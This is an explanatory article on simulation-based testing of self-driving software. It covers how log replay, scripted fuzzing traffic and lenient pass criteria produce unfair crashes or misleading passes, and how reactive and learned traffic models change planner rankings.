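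Some of the 139 at-fault collisions under reactive traffic may have happened because the simulated images were poor, since these get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore counted a moment as trusted only if the vehicle was within 2 or 3 m of the recorded path, depending on the planner, and within 10° of the recorded heading. Of the 139 collisions, 64% happened at trusted moments, which leaves about 50 that might be due to the simulator.

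The reactive traffic is also a model, and the team did not test whether it drives as people do. For UniAD and VAD it produced no collisions that were someone else's fault, whereas real drivers do run into the car in front. So while the 195 is much too high, the 9 may be too low. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. The team replaced its traffic with a few vehicles steered only by the intelligent driver model, which changed both the density and the behaviour of the traffic. This changed whether a run ended in a collision in 52% of UniAD's runs and 45% of TransFuser's, compared with only 5% to 6% when the test was repeated with nothing altered.

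### Why the ranking survived

The four planners finished in the same order under both kinds of traffic despite very different crash counts, largely because Li, Zhao and colleagues ranked them by a driving score that treats at-fault collisions separately. Most of the collisions that log replay created therefore did not count against the planners.

Without that rule, the ranking could have reversed. If each planner's at-fault and not-at-fault collisions are added together (which may count a few runs twice), VAD has the lowest total under log replay, with 70 against 78 each for TransFuser and UniAD and 82 for GaussianFusion. Under reactive traffic, it has the highest, with 46 against 29 to 40 for the others. A tester who counted all crashes under log replay would have judged VAD the safest planner, although it caused the most crashes.

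Ranking planners also takes less information than estimating their crash rates. If an error in the traffic adds about the same number of crashes to every planner, all the totals are wrong but the order stays the same. The order changes only if the error adds more crashes to one planner than to another, and by more than the real difference between them. Such uneven errors are most likely when the planners differ in caution. A planner that drives more slowly than the recorded driver will have more replayed cars run into it, so a tester without a fault rule would rank it below a bolder one.

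The ranking that survived is still only modest evidence, because the experiment tested just four planners and could not statistically separate those ranked next to each other. They were close enough that GaussianFusion had the fewest at-fault collisions under log replay, while UniAD had the fewest under reactive traffic. Log replay with a fault rule may be good enough for a developer comparing two similar versions of the same software, but it cannot be used to estimate how often either version would crash.

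### Crashes that a search program manufactures

In AETHER, the other vehicles' behavior at least started from what real drivers had done. Many researchers instead use a program to generate the traffic. In *fuzzing*, the program generates test cases, runs them, alters those that came closest to a crash, and runs the altered versions. It typically tries to bring the vehicles as close together as possible. Unless the tester also restricts how the other cars may drive, the program can easily do this by steering one of them into the ego vehicle.

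In *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023) assessed who was at fault in crashes with scripted vehicles. As a baseline for their own tool, in which the software under test drives every vehicle, they wrote a simple random generator that surrounds one vehicle running Baidu's Apollo with others that drive at constant speed and ignore both the traffic rules and each other. In 240 hours it produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, and the team judged the other vehicle solely responsible in every one.

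In 1,097 of the 1,109, the other vehicle ran into the back of an ego vehicle that was cruising normally or waiting at a stop line. In the remaining 12, it broke a traffic rule that Apollo expected it to obey. In one of these, the ego vehicle stopped at a stop sign, detected a clear intersection and moved off. The other car ran its own stop sign at 10 m/s and hit it.

The figure of 1,109 describes a deliberately crude generator that its makers built to compare with their own tool, so later papers go too far when they cite it as evidence about scenario generators in general. The makers argued that the crude generator had similar capabilities to the published tools, but they did not run those tools, because those tools relied on a simulator that was no longer maintained and changed vehicles' speeds instantaneously.

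Lu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *DiaVio*, tested Apollo for 24 hours with AV-Fuzzer, a published tool, and got 192 crashes. Two of the team diagnosed each crash separately, and a third settled disagreements. They blamed another vehicle for 151 of the crashes (79%). They also ran DriveFuzz against a simpler driving program that comes with the CARLA simulator. This produced only 19 crashes, and they blamed another vehicle for 10.

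Li, Sifakis and colleagues give a different figure for DriveFuzz, 10 of 31, which they took from a 2024 paper about another tool, TM-fuzzer. The two DriveFuzz results (53% and 32%) come from so few crashes that the difference means little. DriveFuzz also mixes several kinds of traffic, which may be why its share is lower than AV-Fuzzer's. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) report in *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing* that some of its vehicles drive lawfully on autopilot, some carry out a list of manoeuvres, some stand still, and others travel in a straight line to their destination regardless of traffic or rules.

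| How the traffic was produced | Crashes examined | Not the ego vehicle's fault | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vehicles at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) | Huai and colleagues |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) | Lu and colleagues |
| DriveFuzz, run by the DiaVio team | 19 | 10 (53%) | Lu and colleagues |
| DriveFuzz, from the TM-fuzzer paper | 31 | 10 (32%) | Li, Sifakis and colleagues |
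| Random starting states in CARLA | 104 | 25 (24%) | Li, Sifakis and colleagues |
| Vehicles trained by trial and error to cause crashes | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% | Li, Sifakis and colleagues |

The 25 of 104 comes from an earlier paper by the same group. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* examined CARLA's public driving benchmark, in which the simulator's own autopilot drives the surrounding vehicles. About a quarter of the crashes were therefore not the ego vehicle's fault even in traffic that does not follow a fixed script. The last row, which Li, Sifakis and colleagues take from another paper, also concerns vehicles that respond to the ego vehicle. The six rows cover different driving software and different judges, so averaging them would make no sense.

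In the DiaVio study, human judges took three days to decide who was at fault in 211 crashes. A language model trained on US accident reports then did the same job in two hours. The model labelled the ego vehicle at fault in 54 of the AV-Fuzzer crashes, compared with 41 for the human judges.

### Not at fault, but perhaps able to avoid it

All these figures measure fault, which is different from whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash. The Waymo Driver, for instance, avoided most of the reconstructed crashes that another driver had started. None of the six rows records how many of the excused crashes a careful driver would have prevented, so the share of unfair failures may be smaller than the table suggests.

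Researchers differ on when to blame the software under test for a crash. Li, Sifakis and colleagues would not count a crash against the ego vehicle if another car ran a stop sign on a side road. In *DynNPC* (2024, revised 2026), Lu, Tian and colleagues expect the software to behave safely around rule-breakers. They excuse it only when the other vehicle does something unreasonable or physically impossible, such as appearing in an implausible place or changing speed abruptly. Kim and colleagues built DriveFuzz to account for an attacker who might deliberately move a car to make the software fail, so a hostile vehicle is a legitimate part of its tests.

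The harm done by a false rejection also depends on the purpose of the test. Someone looking for bugs can discard the unfair crashes and keep the rest, though this takes some work. Kim and colleagues used DriveFuzz to find 30 previously unknown bugs in two driving systems, although some of its scripted vehicles did not react to other traffic. Someone who wants a pass mark or a crash rate cannot discard crashes this way, because every unfair crash changes the result.

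### Other vehicles that choose their manoeuvres during the run

Besides restricting scripts to adverse scenarios, a tester can cut false rejections by letting the other vehicles choose what to do during the test. DynNPC does this while still searching for scenarios that cause trouble. Its genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most promising test cases, chooses the weather, the traffic lights, and each vehicle's starting position and speed. It also assigns each vehicle a strategy (yield, overtake, or be adversarial), but not a path.

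During the run, the program projects the ego vehicle's path forward at its current speed and lists the manoeuvres that each other vehicle could reasonably begin. A lane change, for example, requires a 30 m gap to the ego vehicle, an indicator light and no solid line. A vehicle at a red light has to stop. If one of these manoeuvres crosses the ego vehicle's expected path, the program selects it. The other vehicle's strategy then sets its speed so that it passes behind the ego vehicle, in front of it, or through the place where the ego vehicle is due to be. The adversarial vehicles react to the ego vehicle to create a conflict, as the crossing car did in ASAM's example, but the program limits which manoeuvres they may make.

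Lu and colleagues compared DynNPC with four earlier tools. They tested Apollo with each tool in five 12-hour runs, with at most four other vehicles. They counted a failure when the ego vehicle collided, crossed a line illegally, ran a red light or did not reach its destination. The table gives the average number of failures per run and how many of them the ego vehicle caused.

| Tool | Straight road | Crossroads |
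|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 36.6 of 245.8 (15%) | not run |
| AutoFuzz | 27.6 of 160.6 (17%) | 15.2 of 112.4 (14%) |
| CRISCO | 67.4 of 138.4 (49%) | 33.4 of 104.0 (32%) |
| BehAVExplor | 75.8 of 101.8 (74%) | 47.4 of 84.8 (56%) |
| DynNPC | 153.4 of 190.2 (81%) | 69.8 of 85.0 (82%) |

AV-Fuzzer reported the most failures on the straight road, but DynNPC found about four times as many that were the ego vehicle's fault. Some of those were clear errors. At an intersection, an oncoming car turned left slowly across the ego vehicle's path, and Apollo marked the car as one to ignore and drove into its side. In another run, two cars had collided and stopped ahead. Apollo mistook them for a single obstacle in the next lane and failed to stop in time.

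According to Lu and colleagues, all four earlier tools decide the other vehicles' behaviour before the run starts, though Li, Sifakis and colleagues class AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz as tools whose traffic depends on the ego vehicle's state. Lu and colleagues report that the share of failures that were the ego vehicle's fault on the straight road ranges from 15% to 74% across the four tools, so a good script can come close to DynNPC there. Reacting helps more at the crossroads, where the right of way changes with the lights and a vehicle that cannot adjust may run a red light. The comparison may be biased, because the team that built DynNPC also built DiaVio, the model it used to help assign blame, though the team checked the results by hand.

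About a fifth of DynNPC's failures were still not the ego vehicle's fault. Most of these came from lane changes that kept the 30 m gap but left too little time to brake. Under the formula in Regulation 157, a 30 m gap is enough only at closing speeds up to about 61 km/h, assuming the other car then holds its speed. Lu and colleagues point out that a longer minimum gap would remove more of these cases. It would also remove some close cut-ins that the ego vehicle could have handled, which are among the hardest fair tests.

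## How can a vehicle pass a scripted test without being safe?

A tester runs a scripted test to find out whether the ego vehicle can handle a particular difficulty. If the vehicle passes without showing that it can, the result is a *false acceptance*. False acceptances are harder to spot than false rejections because testers have more reason to investigate a crash than an uneventful run.

### The conflict that never happens

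Suppose a scripted car drives through an intersection at 10 m/s, and both it and the ego vehicle start 50 m from the point where their paths cross. The tester expects the ego vehicle to approach at 10 m/s too, so the two would collide after 5 seconds unless the ego vehicle brakes. If the ego vehicle drives at 8 m/s, it arrives after 6.25 seconds, when the other car is 12.5 m past the crossing point. The ego vehicle had nothing to avoid, but a test that checks only for collisions counts the run as a pass.

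For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles* (2022), Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes. Eleven said it was difficult to bring about the condition they wanted to test. One said that the vehicle "may actively try to avoid this scene". Another pointed out that a test driver could repeat a cut-in a little closer, but nobody can ask a self-driving vehicle to do this. The team looked for published solutions and found none.

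A cut-in rebuilt in simulation can be a much easier test than the recorded one, even at the same closing speed. In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a cut-in from recorded motorway traffic and let Apollo drive the ego vehicle. The other car began its lane change 7 m away in the recording but about 36 m away in the simulation, which the team attributes to Apollo slowing down when it detected the car. Under the cut-in formula in Regulation 157, a system must cope with a 7 m gap at closing speeds up to about 26 km/h, and with a 36 m gap up to about 68 km/h.

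A conflict that never develops can still be a good sign. If the vehicle slowed because it anticipated the conflict, as the Waymo Driver did in staged emergencies on the test track, it would probably do the same on the road. But the run does not show what the vehicle would do at 7 m, for instance if a lorry had hidden the other car until the last moment. A vehicle that slowed for a bad reason, such as braking for an obstacle that wasn't there, would also pass. Testers can tell these cases apart only if they check whether the intended situation occurred and record the run as void if it did not.

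### Tying the script to the ego vehicle

Triggers tied to the ego vehicle restore some of the lost conflicts. In an example from *SceML* (2021), a language for describing scenarios, a cyclist sets off when the ego vehicle comes within a set radius. *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) uses time instead of distance for a pedestrian who crosses the road. If x is the ego vehicle's distance from the crossing point and v is its speed, the condition is

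|x / v| ≤ 2.5 s

The time-based trigger works better when the vehicle's speed is unpredictable. With a 30 m trigger radius, a vehicle at 50 km/h reaches the crossing point in 2.2 seconds and one at 30 km/h in 3.6 seconds. With the time-based trigger, both reach it in 2.5 seconds.

The two vehicles still don't face equally hard tests. To stop at the crossing point, the faster one must brake at 2.8 m/s² and the slower one at only 1.7 m/s². Either can also slow down further after the trigger to let the pedestrian finish crossing. A vehicle that stops well short of the crossing never sets off the trigger, because x/v grows without limit as v falls to zero. The ontology's example ends the run if the ego vehicle has not reached its destination after 100 seconds, so a tester would at least notice a vehicle that never arrived.

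*Automatic Generation of Scenarios for System-level Simulation-based Verification of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) reports runs in which the scripted vehicles failed to reach their required positions because the ego vehicle was travelling too fast or too slowly.

A script can also keep correcting the other car's speed. Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein (2025), in *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, simulated 435,456 tests at one intersection to find out how much such corrections matter. A car from the right crossed the ego vehicle's path in one of three ways:

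- It held a constant speed.
- It sped up or slowed down to arrive at the same moment as the ego vehicle, then held its speed for the last part of the approach (up to two seconds).
- It kept correcting its speed all the way to the conflict point.

The ego vehicle had one of four simple controllers. One did not react to the other car, one made emergency stops, one gently sped up or slowed down to avoid a conflict, and one combined the last two. With each controller, the vehicle either kept its speed on the approach or slowed to 3 m/s.

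Continuous correction generally produced the most crashes, so it restored many of the conflicts that a constant-speed car would have missed. It also left the ego vehicle only one reliable way to escape, stopping before the conflict area. It therefore reduces some false acceptances but adds some false rejections. The intermediate method produced more crashes than constant speed for controllers without emergency braking, but fewer for those with it, because aiming the scripted car at the middle of the conflict made the emergency stop easier. Glasmacher and colleagues advise against comparing results from tests whose other vehicles move by different methods. They suggest correcting those vehicles' motion up to the last moment to find failures, and using a more realistic model to represent ordinary drivers.

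### Passing without having to do anything

Even when the script runs as planned, the vehicle may not have to react to anything. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Li and colleagues, gives the example of a green light that the ego vehicle can pass without changing speed. Suppose the vehicle is 40 m from the light and travelling at 50 km/h, so it arrives in 2.9 seconds. If the light stays green for longer than that, even a vehicle that cannot detect traffic lights passes the test. If the light instead turns yellow immediately and red two seconds later, that vehicle is still 12 m away when the light turns red, and it drives through. A vehicle that brakes at 3 m/s² as soon as the light turns yellow stops in about 32 m, before reaching the light.

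They make the same point about merging. Let the ego vehicle start at distance x_e from the merge point with speed v_e, and the approaching car at distance x_a with speed v_a. Neither changes speed, and a collision is possible only if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time, which requires

|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a

At equal speeds this becomes |x_e − x_a| ≤ 2d. If d is 5 m, an ego vehicle that does not react to the other car passes whenever the two starting distances differ by more than 10 m. If a tester drew both distances at random between 0 and 100 m, it would pass 81% of runs.

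Li and colleagues call a scenario *irrelevant* if the ego vehicle can succeed without changing its initial speed, and they recommend using only test cases that it would fail by holding that speed. A tester can run each case beforehand with a dummy vehicle that holds its speed, like the first of Glasmacher's four controllers, and discard the cases that the dummy passes. But needless braking shows up only when nothing requires the vehicle to brake, so a tester looking for needless caution has to keep some of these easy cases and judge them by a stricter oracle.

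An unsafe vehicle can pass a scripted test if the pass criterion is lenient. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on 14 skills in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity track. Because they could not set the vehicle's speed, they defined each cut-in by the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars. Autoware passed a test case if none of its three runs ended in a collision.

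A vehicle can pass a no-collision test while driving too timidly or too boldly to be trusted in slightly different circumstances. Autoware passed all 36 cut-in cases but over-reacted in 81% of them. It also passed all 36 cases in which a car travelling in the same direction drifted into its lane, although Liu and colleagues classed its driving before the encroachment as aggressive in 51% of them. The no-collision rule did expose other weaknesses, since Autoware failed eight of the 14 skills and hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases.

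In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) proposed a scheme in which breaking certain rules fails the vehicle outright. For example, one collision is enough if everyone else behaves reasonably. Other faults, such as leaving too small a safety margin or behaving inconsiderately, earn a severity score, which the tester combines with scores from many similar cases before deciding. Under this scheme, a single run can prove that the vehicle is unacceptable, but a run without a failure does not prove that it is acceptable.

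### Passing the hard case and failing the easy one

Nobody can run every test case, so testers often run the hardest ones and assume that a vehicle that passes them would also pass the easier ones. Li and colleagues examine when this inference is valid. They call one test case more critical than another if every way of driving that is safe in the first is also safe in the second. For example, any manoeuvre that lets the ego vehicle merge safely ahead of a car 30 m away is also safe if that car is 40 m away. They call an autopilot *rational* if, whenever it passes a test case, it also passes every less critical one.

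Researchers tested eight open autopilots in simulation. Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators are modular, with separate components for tasks such as detecting objects and planning a path. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are end-to-end AI systems. The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing intersections with yield signs and with traffic lights. For each starting position and speed of the vehicle under test, they varied the distances of an approaching car and a stationary vehicle ahead, using values around the hardest that still left a safe way through.

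Five of the eight systems, Apollo and all four end-to-end ones, were not rational because they drove unsafely in some cases easier than ones they had passed. Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of merges, and a test that checks only for collisions would pass those merges.

| Autopilot | Unsafe in a case easier than one it had passed | Determinate when braking | Determinate when accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
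| Apollo | 3.9% of lane changes | No | No |
| Autoware | None found | No | No |
| CARLA autopilot | None found | No | No |
| LGSVL autopilot | None found | Yes | No |
| InterFuser | 1.7% of merges, 3.8% of lane changes | No | No |
| MILE | 7.3% of crossings with traffic lights | No | No |
| Transfuser | 4.2% of merges | No | No |
| LMDrive | 4.9% of merges | No | No |

The percentages are shares of the chosen test cases, so they do not estimate how often such errors would happen on a road. Some of the smallest might also reflect random differences between runs. Still, an error rate of a few per cent among cases a tester would have skipped is enough to undermine the inference, because those cases do not look dangerous.

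An autopilot can be rational without driving well. At intersections with yield signs, Autoware drove unsafely in 61.2% of cases and the LGSVL autopilot in 58.1%, mostly by misjudging whether there was time to go first. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, reports some merges in which Autoware moved off only when the approaching car was more than 140 m away, although 80.7 m would have been enough. A vehicle that applied such a threshold consistently could be rational and still hold up traffic.

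Small changes that should make no difference can also alter the result. LMDrive merged successfully ahead of a car 35 m from the merge point. With a second car behind the first, 45 m from the merge point, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Li and colleagues report that some autopilots pass a test and then fail it when the tester rotates the whole arrangement of vehicles on the map but keeps their distances and speeds the same.

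### Passing from the start and failing from halfway

The last two columns of the table concern a different shortcut. A vehicle that brakes from 30 m/s to a standstill passes through every lower speed on the way, so a tester may assume that one successful stop also covers stops that begin at those speeds. Li and colleagues call an autopilot *determinate* if this assumption holds. Suppose an autopilot drives through the states q(0), …, q(n) while the traffic goes through s(0), …, s(n). If the autopilot is determinate, a new run started from any intermediate state q(i), with the traffic in s(i), goes through the same remaining states q(i), …, q(n). A determinate autopilot may choose between braking and going first, which a deterministic one could not, but it must then carry out that choice consistently.

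A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b meets the condition while braking. Slowing from v to v′ takes (v² − v′²)/2b metres, so the distance it still needs to reach a given speed depends only on its current speed. At 6 m/s², stopping from 27.5 m/s takes 63 m, whether the vehicle has just begun to brake or was already braking from 30 m/s.

Apollo and Autoware needed more distance to stop from 27.5 m/s when they started braking at that speed than when they were already braking from 30 m/s. The difference was 26.0 m for Apollo and 22.1 m for Autoware. Part of it may arise because the test describes a vehicle's state by its position and speed, which do not show whether the brakes are already on. At 27.5 m/s a vehicle covers 26 m in just under a second, so a delay in building up braking force could explain much of the difference. Whatever the cause, a tester who relied on the run from 30 m/s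 would underestimate the stopping distance from 27.5 m/s by more than 20 m.

In one run, CARLA's autopilot started 11.05 m from the conflict point at 5.0 m/s, with another car approaching from 27.6 m away. It accelerated, crossed in time and stopped behind the vehicle ahead. Partway through, it had travelled 2.7 m and was moving at 6.3 m/s, and the other car was 20.75 m from the conflict point. When a new run started from exactly that state, the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the approaching car.

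Li and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees for essential properties of autopilots, and recommend that developers design for rationality and determinacy from the outset. All eight autopilots in the study are open, so the results do not establish how commercial systems would perform. The argument applies mainly to testers who infer from a few passes that a vehicle would pass many other cases. A tester who estimates a failure rate from randomly sampled cases does not need rationality or determinacy, but does need far more runs.

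### A crash between two other cars

A pass can also mislead because the oracle, which determines whether the vehicle passes, covers only events involving that vehicle. The oracle in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, is typical. Every category in its fault rule requires contact with the vehicle under test, so the rule doesn't cover a crash between two other cars.

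Suppose the ego vehicle turns left across the path of an oncoming car, B, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Another car, C, follows 10 m behind B at the same speed. B's driver is startled and brakes at 6 m/s². C's driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk to 7 m and C is closing at 6 m/s, so it hits B about 2.2 seconds after B started to brake. The ego vehicle completes its turn without being hit and reaches its destination.

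This crash cannot happen in a fixed script, because B holds its speed. If the ego vehicle clears the lane half a second before B arrives, there is no collision and the run passes. With traffic that brakes, C hits B, but an oracle that checks only for collisions involving the ego vehicle still passes the run. An oracle that checked right of way might catch the turn itself, but Li and colleagues found that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at red lights. Simulated traffic that reacts too quickly would also hide the crash, because a C that braked at the same instant as B would stop in time.

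A whole-scene oracle would record B's emergency braking and the collision between B and C at a closing speed of 6 m/s, but it would then have to determine whether the ego vehicle contributed. Simulated cars sometimes crash for unrelated reasons. In the 2023 study in which scripted vehicles failed to get into position, some also collided with each other while changing lanes because the planned movements did not match the simulator's vehicle dynamics. Counting every crash in the scene against the ego vehicle would therefore produce new false rejections.

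Testers can address this by running the scene twice and changing only how the ego vehicle drives. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) does this for language models that steer simulated cars through city traffic. The traffic simulator's own controller drives the ego vehicle in the first run, and the model under test drives it in the second. The difference between the runs gives the additional collisions, delays and failures to arrive among the other vehicles. In the example above, if the ego vehicle waited for B and C to pass in the first run, there would be no crash, so testers would attribute the collision to the turn. The comparison would not settle how to divide the blame, because C was following only 0.7 seconds behind B.

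In the benchmark's runs with several model-driven cars, all nine models reduced the share of surrounding vehicles that reached their destinations. Two of them, GPT-5.6-Sol and MIMO-V2.6-Pro, had no collisions of their own in any of the 112 tasks, so an oracle that counted only the ego vehicle's collisions would have given them a perfect score. Part of the drop in arrivals comes from the benchmark's strict deadline, which normally falls ten seconds after the last required vehicle arrives in the first run, or after the last scheduled event if that is later. A modest delay can therefore count as a failure to arrive. The models were also general-purpose language models rather than systems built to drive, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about robotaxis.

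## Does traffic that reacts solve the problem?

Cars B and C collide only if B's driver responds to the ego vehicle, so a tester needs reactive traffic to see that crash. Li and colleagues found with AETHER that reactive traffic also removes most of the rear-end collisions that log replay produces through no fault of the ego vehicle. But the result of every run then depends on how well the traffic model imitates drivers. If the model is poor, simulated cars can hit an ego vehicle that did nothing wrong, or yield so readily that an ego vehicle passes when it should have failed.

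Engineers build reactive traffic mainly by writing rules for how drivers behave or by training neural networks on recordings of real driving.

### A rule for following the car ahead

The usual rule is the intelligent driver model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) presented in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. They wanted to explain traffic jams on German motorways, and simulations with identical drivers in a single lane reproduced the main patterns. The model gives each car's acceleration as

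dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s is the gap to the car ahead and Δv is the speed at which that gap closes. The gap the driver wants, s*, is the sum of a standstill distance s₀, the distance covered in the following time T, and an extra margin that grows with the closing speed. Treiber and colleagues set T to 1.6 seconds, the maximum acceleration a to 0.73 m/s², the comfortable braking rate b to 1.67 m/s², and δ to 4.

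Suppose the ego vehicle pulls out of a side road at 5 m/s, 30 m in front of a car that is travelling at its preferred speed of 15 m/s. If s₀ is 2 m, the desired gap is

s* = 2 + 15 × 1.6 + (15 × 10) / (2√(0.73 × 1.67)) ≈ 94 m

Because v equals v₀, the first two terms in the brackets cancel, and the car brakes at 0.73 × (94/30)² ≈ 7.2 m/s². This is emergency braking, although 1.7 m/s² would be just enough to prevent a collision if the ego vehicle held its speed. If the ego vehicle pulled out 20 m ahead, the formula would give 16 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage. The formula has no reaction time, so the car starts braking at the next simulation step.

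Treiber and colleagues list the absence of accidents among the model's advantages. That makes sense for studying traffic jams, but in a safety test it means the simulated drivers can avoid crashes with a reckless ego vehicle that real drivers could not. A simulator can limit how hard these drivers brake and delay their reactions, but the tester then has to decide what values are realistic.

At junctions, IDM cars can yield too little, because each responds only to the vehicle ahead of it in its lane. In one example in *nuPlan-R*, a car approaching from the right always takes the right of way as if the ego vehicle were not there. IDM traffic can also look unnatural on motorways. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated about 20,000 km of it, using settings that other researchers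 had fitted to drivers in Virginia and Shanghai. They judged the resulting speeds and gaps clearly abnormal, though they could not compare them directly with the original recordings because they had no access to them.

### Models learned from recordings

A learned traffic model takes a map and the recent movements of every road user in the scene, predicts what each will do next, and repeats this as the scene develops. The model in Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026), for example, selects each road user's next movement from a vocabulary of 2,048 short motion segments, with separate vocabularies for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Other models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a set of plausible paths.

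Learned models can reproduce habits that nobody wrote down, such as edging round a turning car. But small errors accumulate, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Baidu therefore trains its model in three stages. The model first learns to imitate recordings, then trains on situations that its own predictions have produced, and finally is penalised for collisions and for crossing hard boundaries such as barriers.

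*SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye and colleagues, 2021) used an early learned model of reactive traffic to test a planner that imitated human drivers. The planner's vehicle had 60 rear collisions under log replay and two in reactive traffic. Reactive traffic also revealed that, at some junctions, the planner relied on the movement of neighbouring vehicles as its signal to set off. Log replay hid this fault because the replayed vehicles moved off as they had in the recording. The reactive vehicles did not provide this signal, so the planner kept waiting.

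### nuPlan-R: new traffic, new winners

The nuPlan benchmark starts its simulations from recorded real-world driving situations, and in its original reactive mode the other cars follow IDM. IDM is also one of the planners under test, as Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) describe in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. In this mode, that planner is therefore tested among cars that follow its own rule.

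*nuPlan-R* replaces the IDM cars with a diffusion model. The model drives only the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, chosen by distance, relative speed and heading, and the rest follow the recording. The team ran eight planners in both kinds of traffic. The scores below are out of 100 and combine measures such as collisions, comfort and progress on a set of difficult scenarios.

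| Planner | Type | Score in IDM traffic (rank) | Score in learned traffic (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned adjustments | 76.1 (1) | 67.4 (3) |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 (2) | 67.3 (4) |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.8 (3) | 75.7 (1) |
| IDM | Rules | 62.3 (4) | 57.5 (5) |
| PlanTF | Learned | 60.3 (5) | 73.4 (2) |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.4 (6) | 51.1 (7) |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.1 (7) | 55.7 (6) |
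| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.8 (8) | 46.1 (8) |
| Recorded human driver | For comparison | 68.8 | 85.9 |

The two leaders in IDM traffic lost about eight points each, and two learned planners overtook them. The paper concludes that rule-based planners benefited from the simplified traffic and that learned planners clearly improve in the new benchmark. However, one learned planner, RasterModel, scored lower. The ranking changed only on the difficult scenarios. On a second, randomly sampled set, all eight planners finished in the same order in both kinds of traffic, with PDM-Closed first at 91.6 and 90.6.

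The new leaders don't necessarily avoid serious failures more often. On the difficult scenarios in learned traffic, PDM-Closed avoided major failures, such as severe collisions or leaving the road, in 80.9% of runs, and PlanTF in 79.4%. PlanTF overtook PDM-Closed by scoring higher in the runs that both completed without such a failure. A tester interested mainly in crashes would have little reason to prefer either one.

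The bottom row, where the ego vehicle moves exactly as the human driver did in the recording, is a useful check on the traffic itself. This replay scored 68.8 among IDM cars and 85.9 among learned ones on the difficult set, and 75.9 and 94.3 on the random set. A driver who coped with the real situation should not lose roughly a quarter or more of the available points, so the IDM traffic probably caused much of the loss. But the check favours traffic that stays close to the recording, because the replayed human cannot adjust when other cars do something new. The learned planners could have gained for a similar reason, since they and the traffic model all learned to imitate recorded driving, and the experiment cannot separate that effect from better driving.

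### Testing the traffic instead of the planner

The learned traffic in nuPlan-R resembles recorded traffic, but that doesn't establish how it behaves when the ego vehicle does something that nobody recorded. *ReactSim-Bench* tests this by moving the ego vehicle along a fixed path and evaluating the traffic instead of the ego vehicle.

The team built 2,636 test scenarios from nuPlan recordings. For each one, a planner generated alternative paths for the ego vehicle, such as turning in another direction, changing lane, or braking where the recorded car had kept going. The team used automatic rules to discard paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road or caused no conflict, and then checked the rest by hand. It kept only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably have avoided. When the other vehicles replayed the recording, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in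 83% of scenarios.

The team also ran each model through an older kind of test, in which the model drives every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and scores better the closer it stays to the recording. The table compares the two tests, counting only collisions with the ego vehicle where the other vehicle was at fault.

| Traffic model | Average distance from the recorded paths | Collisions per 100 scenarios when the model drives everyone | Collisions per 100 scenarios when the ego vehicle departs from the recording |
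|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 8.2 | 22.8 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 25.3 | 62.0 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| Log replay | – | – | 98.3 |

Every learned model reacted better than log replay, but models that fitted the recordings better did not always react better. MTR strayed furthest from the recorded paths, yet it had about as few collisions as the three best-fitting models and far fewer than CTG. However, its vehicles broke the benchmark's steering limits at a rate of 14.3%, compared with 2.5% for the recorded vehicles, so some of their successful reactions may have been manoeuvres that a real car cannot make. The paper also cites CATK, which fits the recordings slightly better than SMART but reacts slightly worse. The difference in reactions amounts to about two collisions in 2,636 scenarios,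 which is too small to be evidence either way.

The larger finding, shown in the last two columns, is that collisions increased more than tenfold for the three best-fitting models when they no longer controlled the ego vehicle. A model that controls every vehicle can coordinate the others with the ego vehicle's next move. It is also trained on recordings in which the other drivers were responding to a competent human, so its training data contains few examples of how people respond to a mistake. Updating the predictions more often generally helped, because the model could then respond sooner to what the ego vehicle had done.

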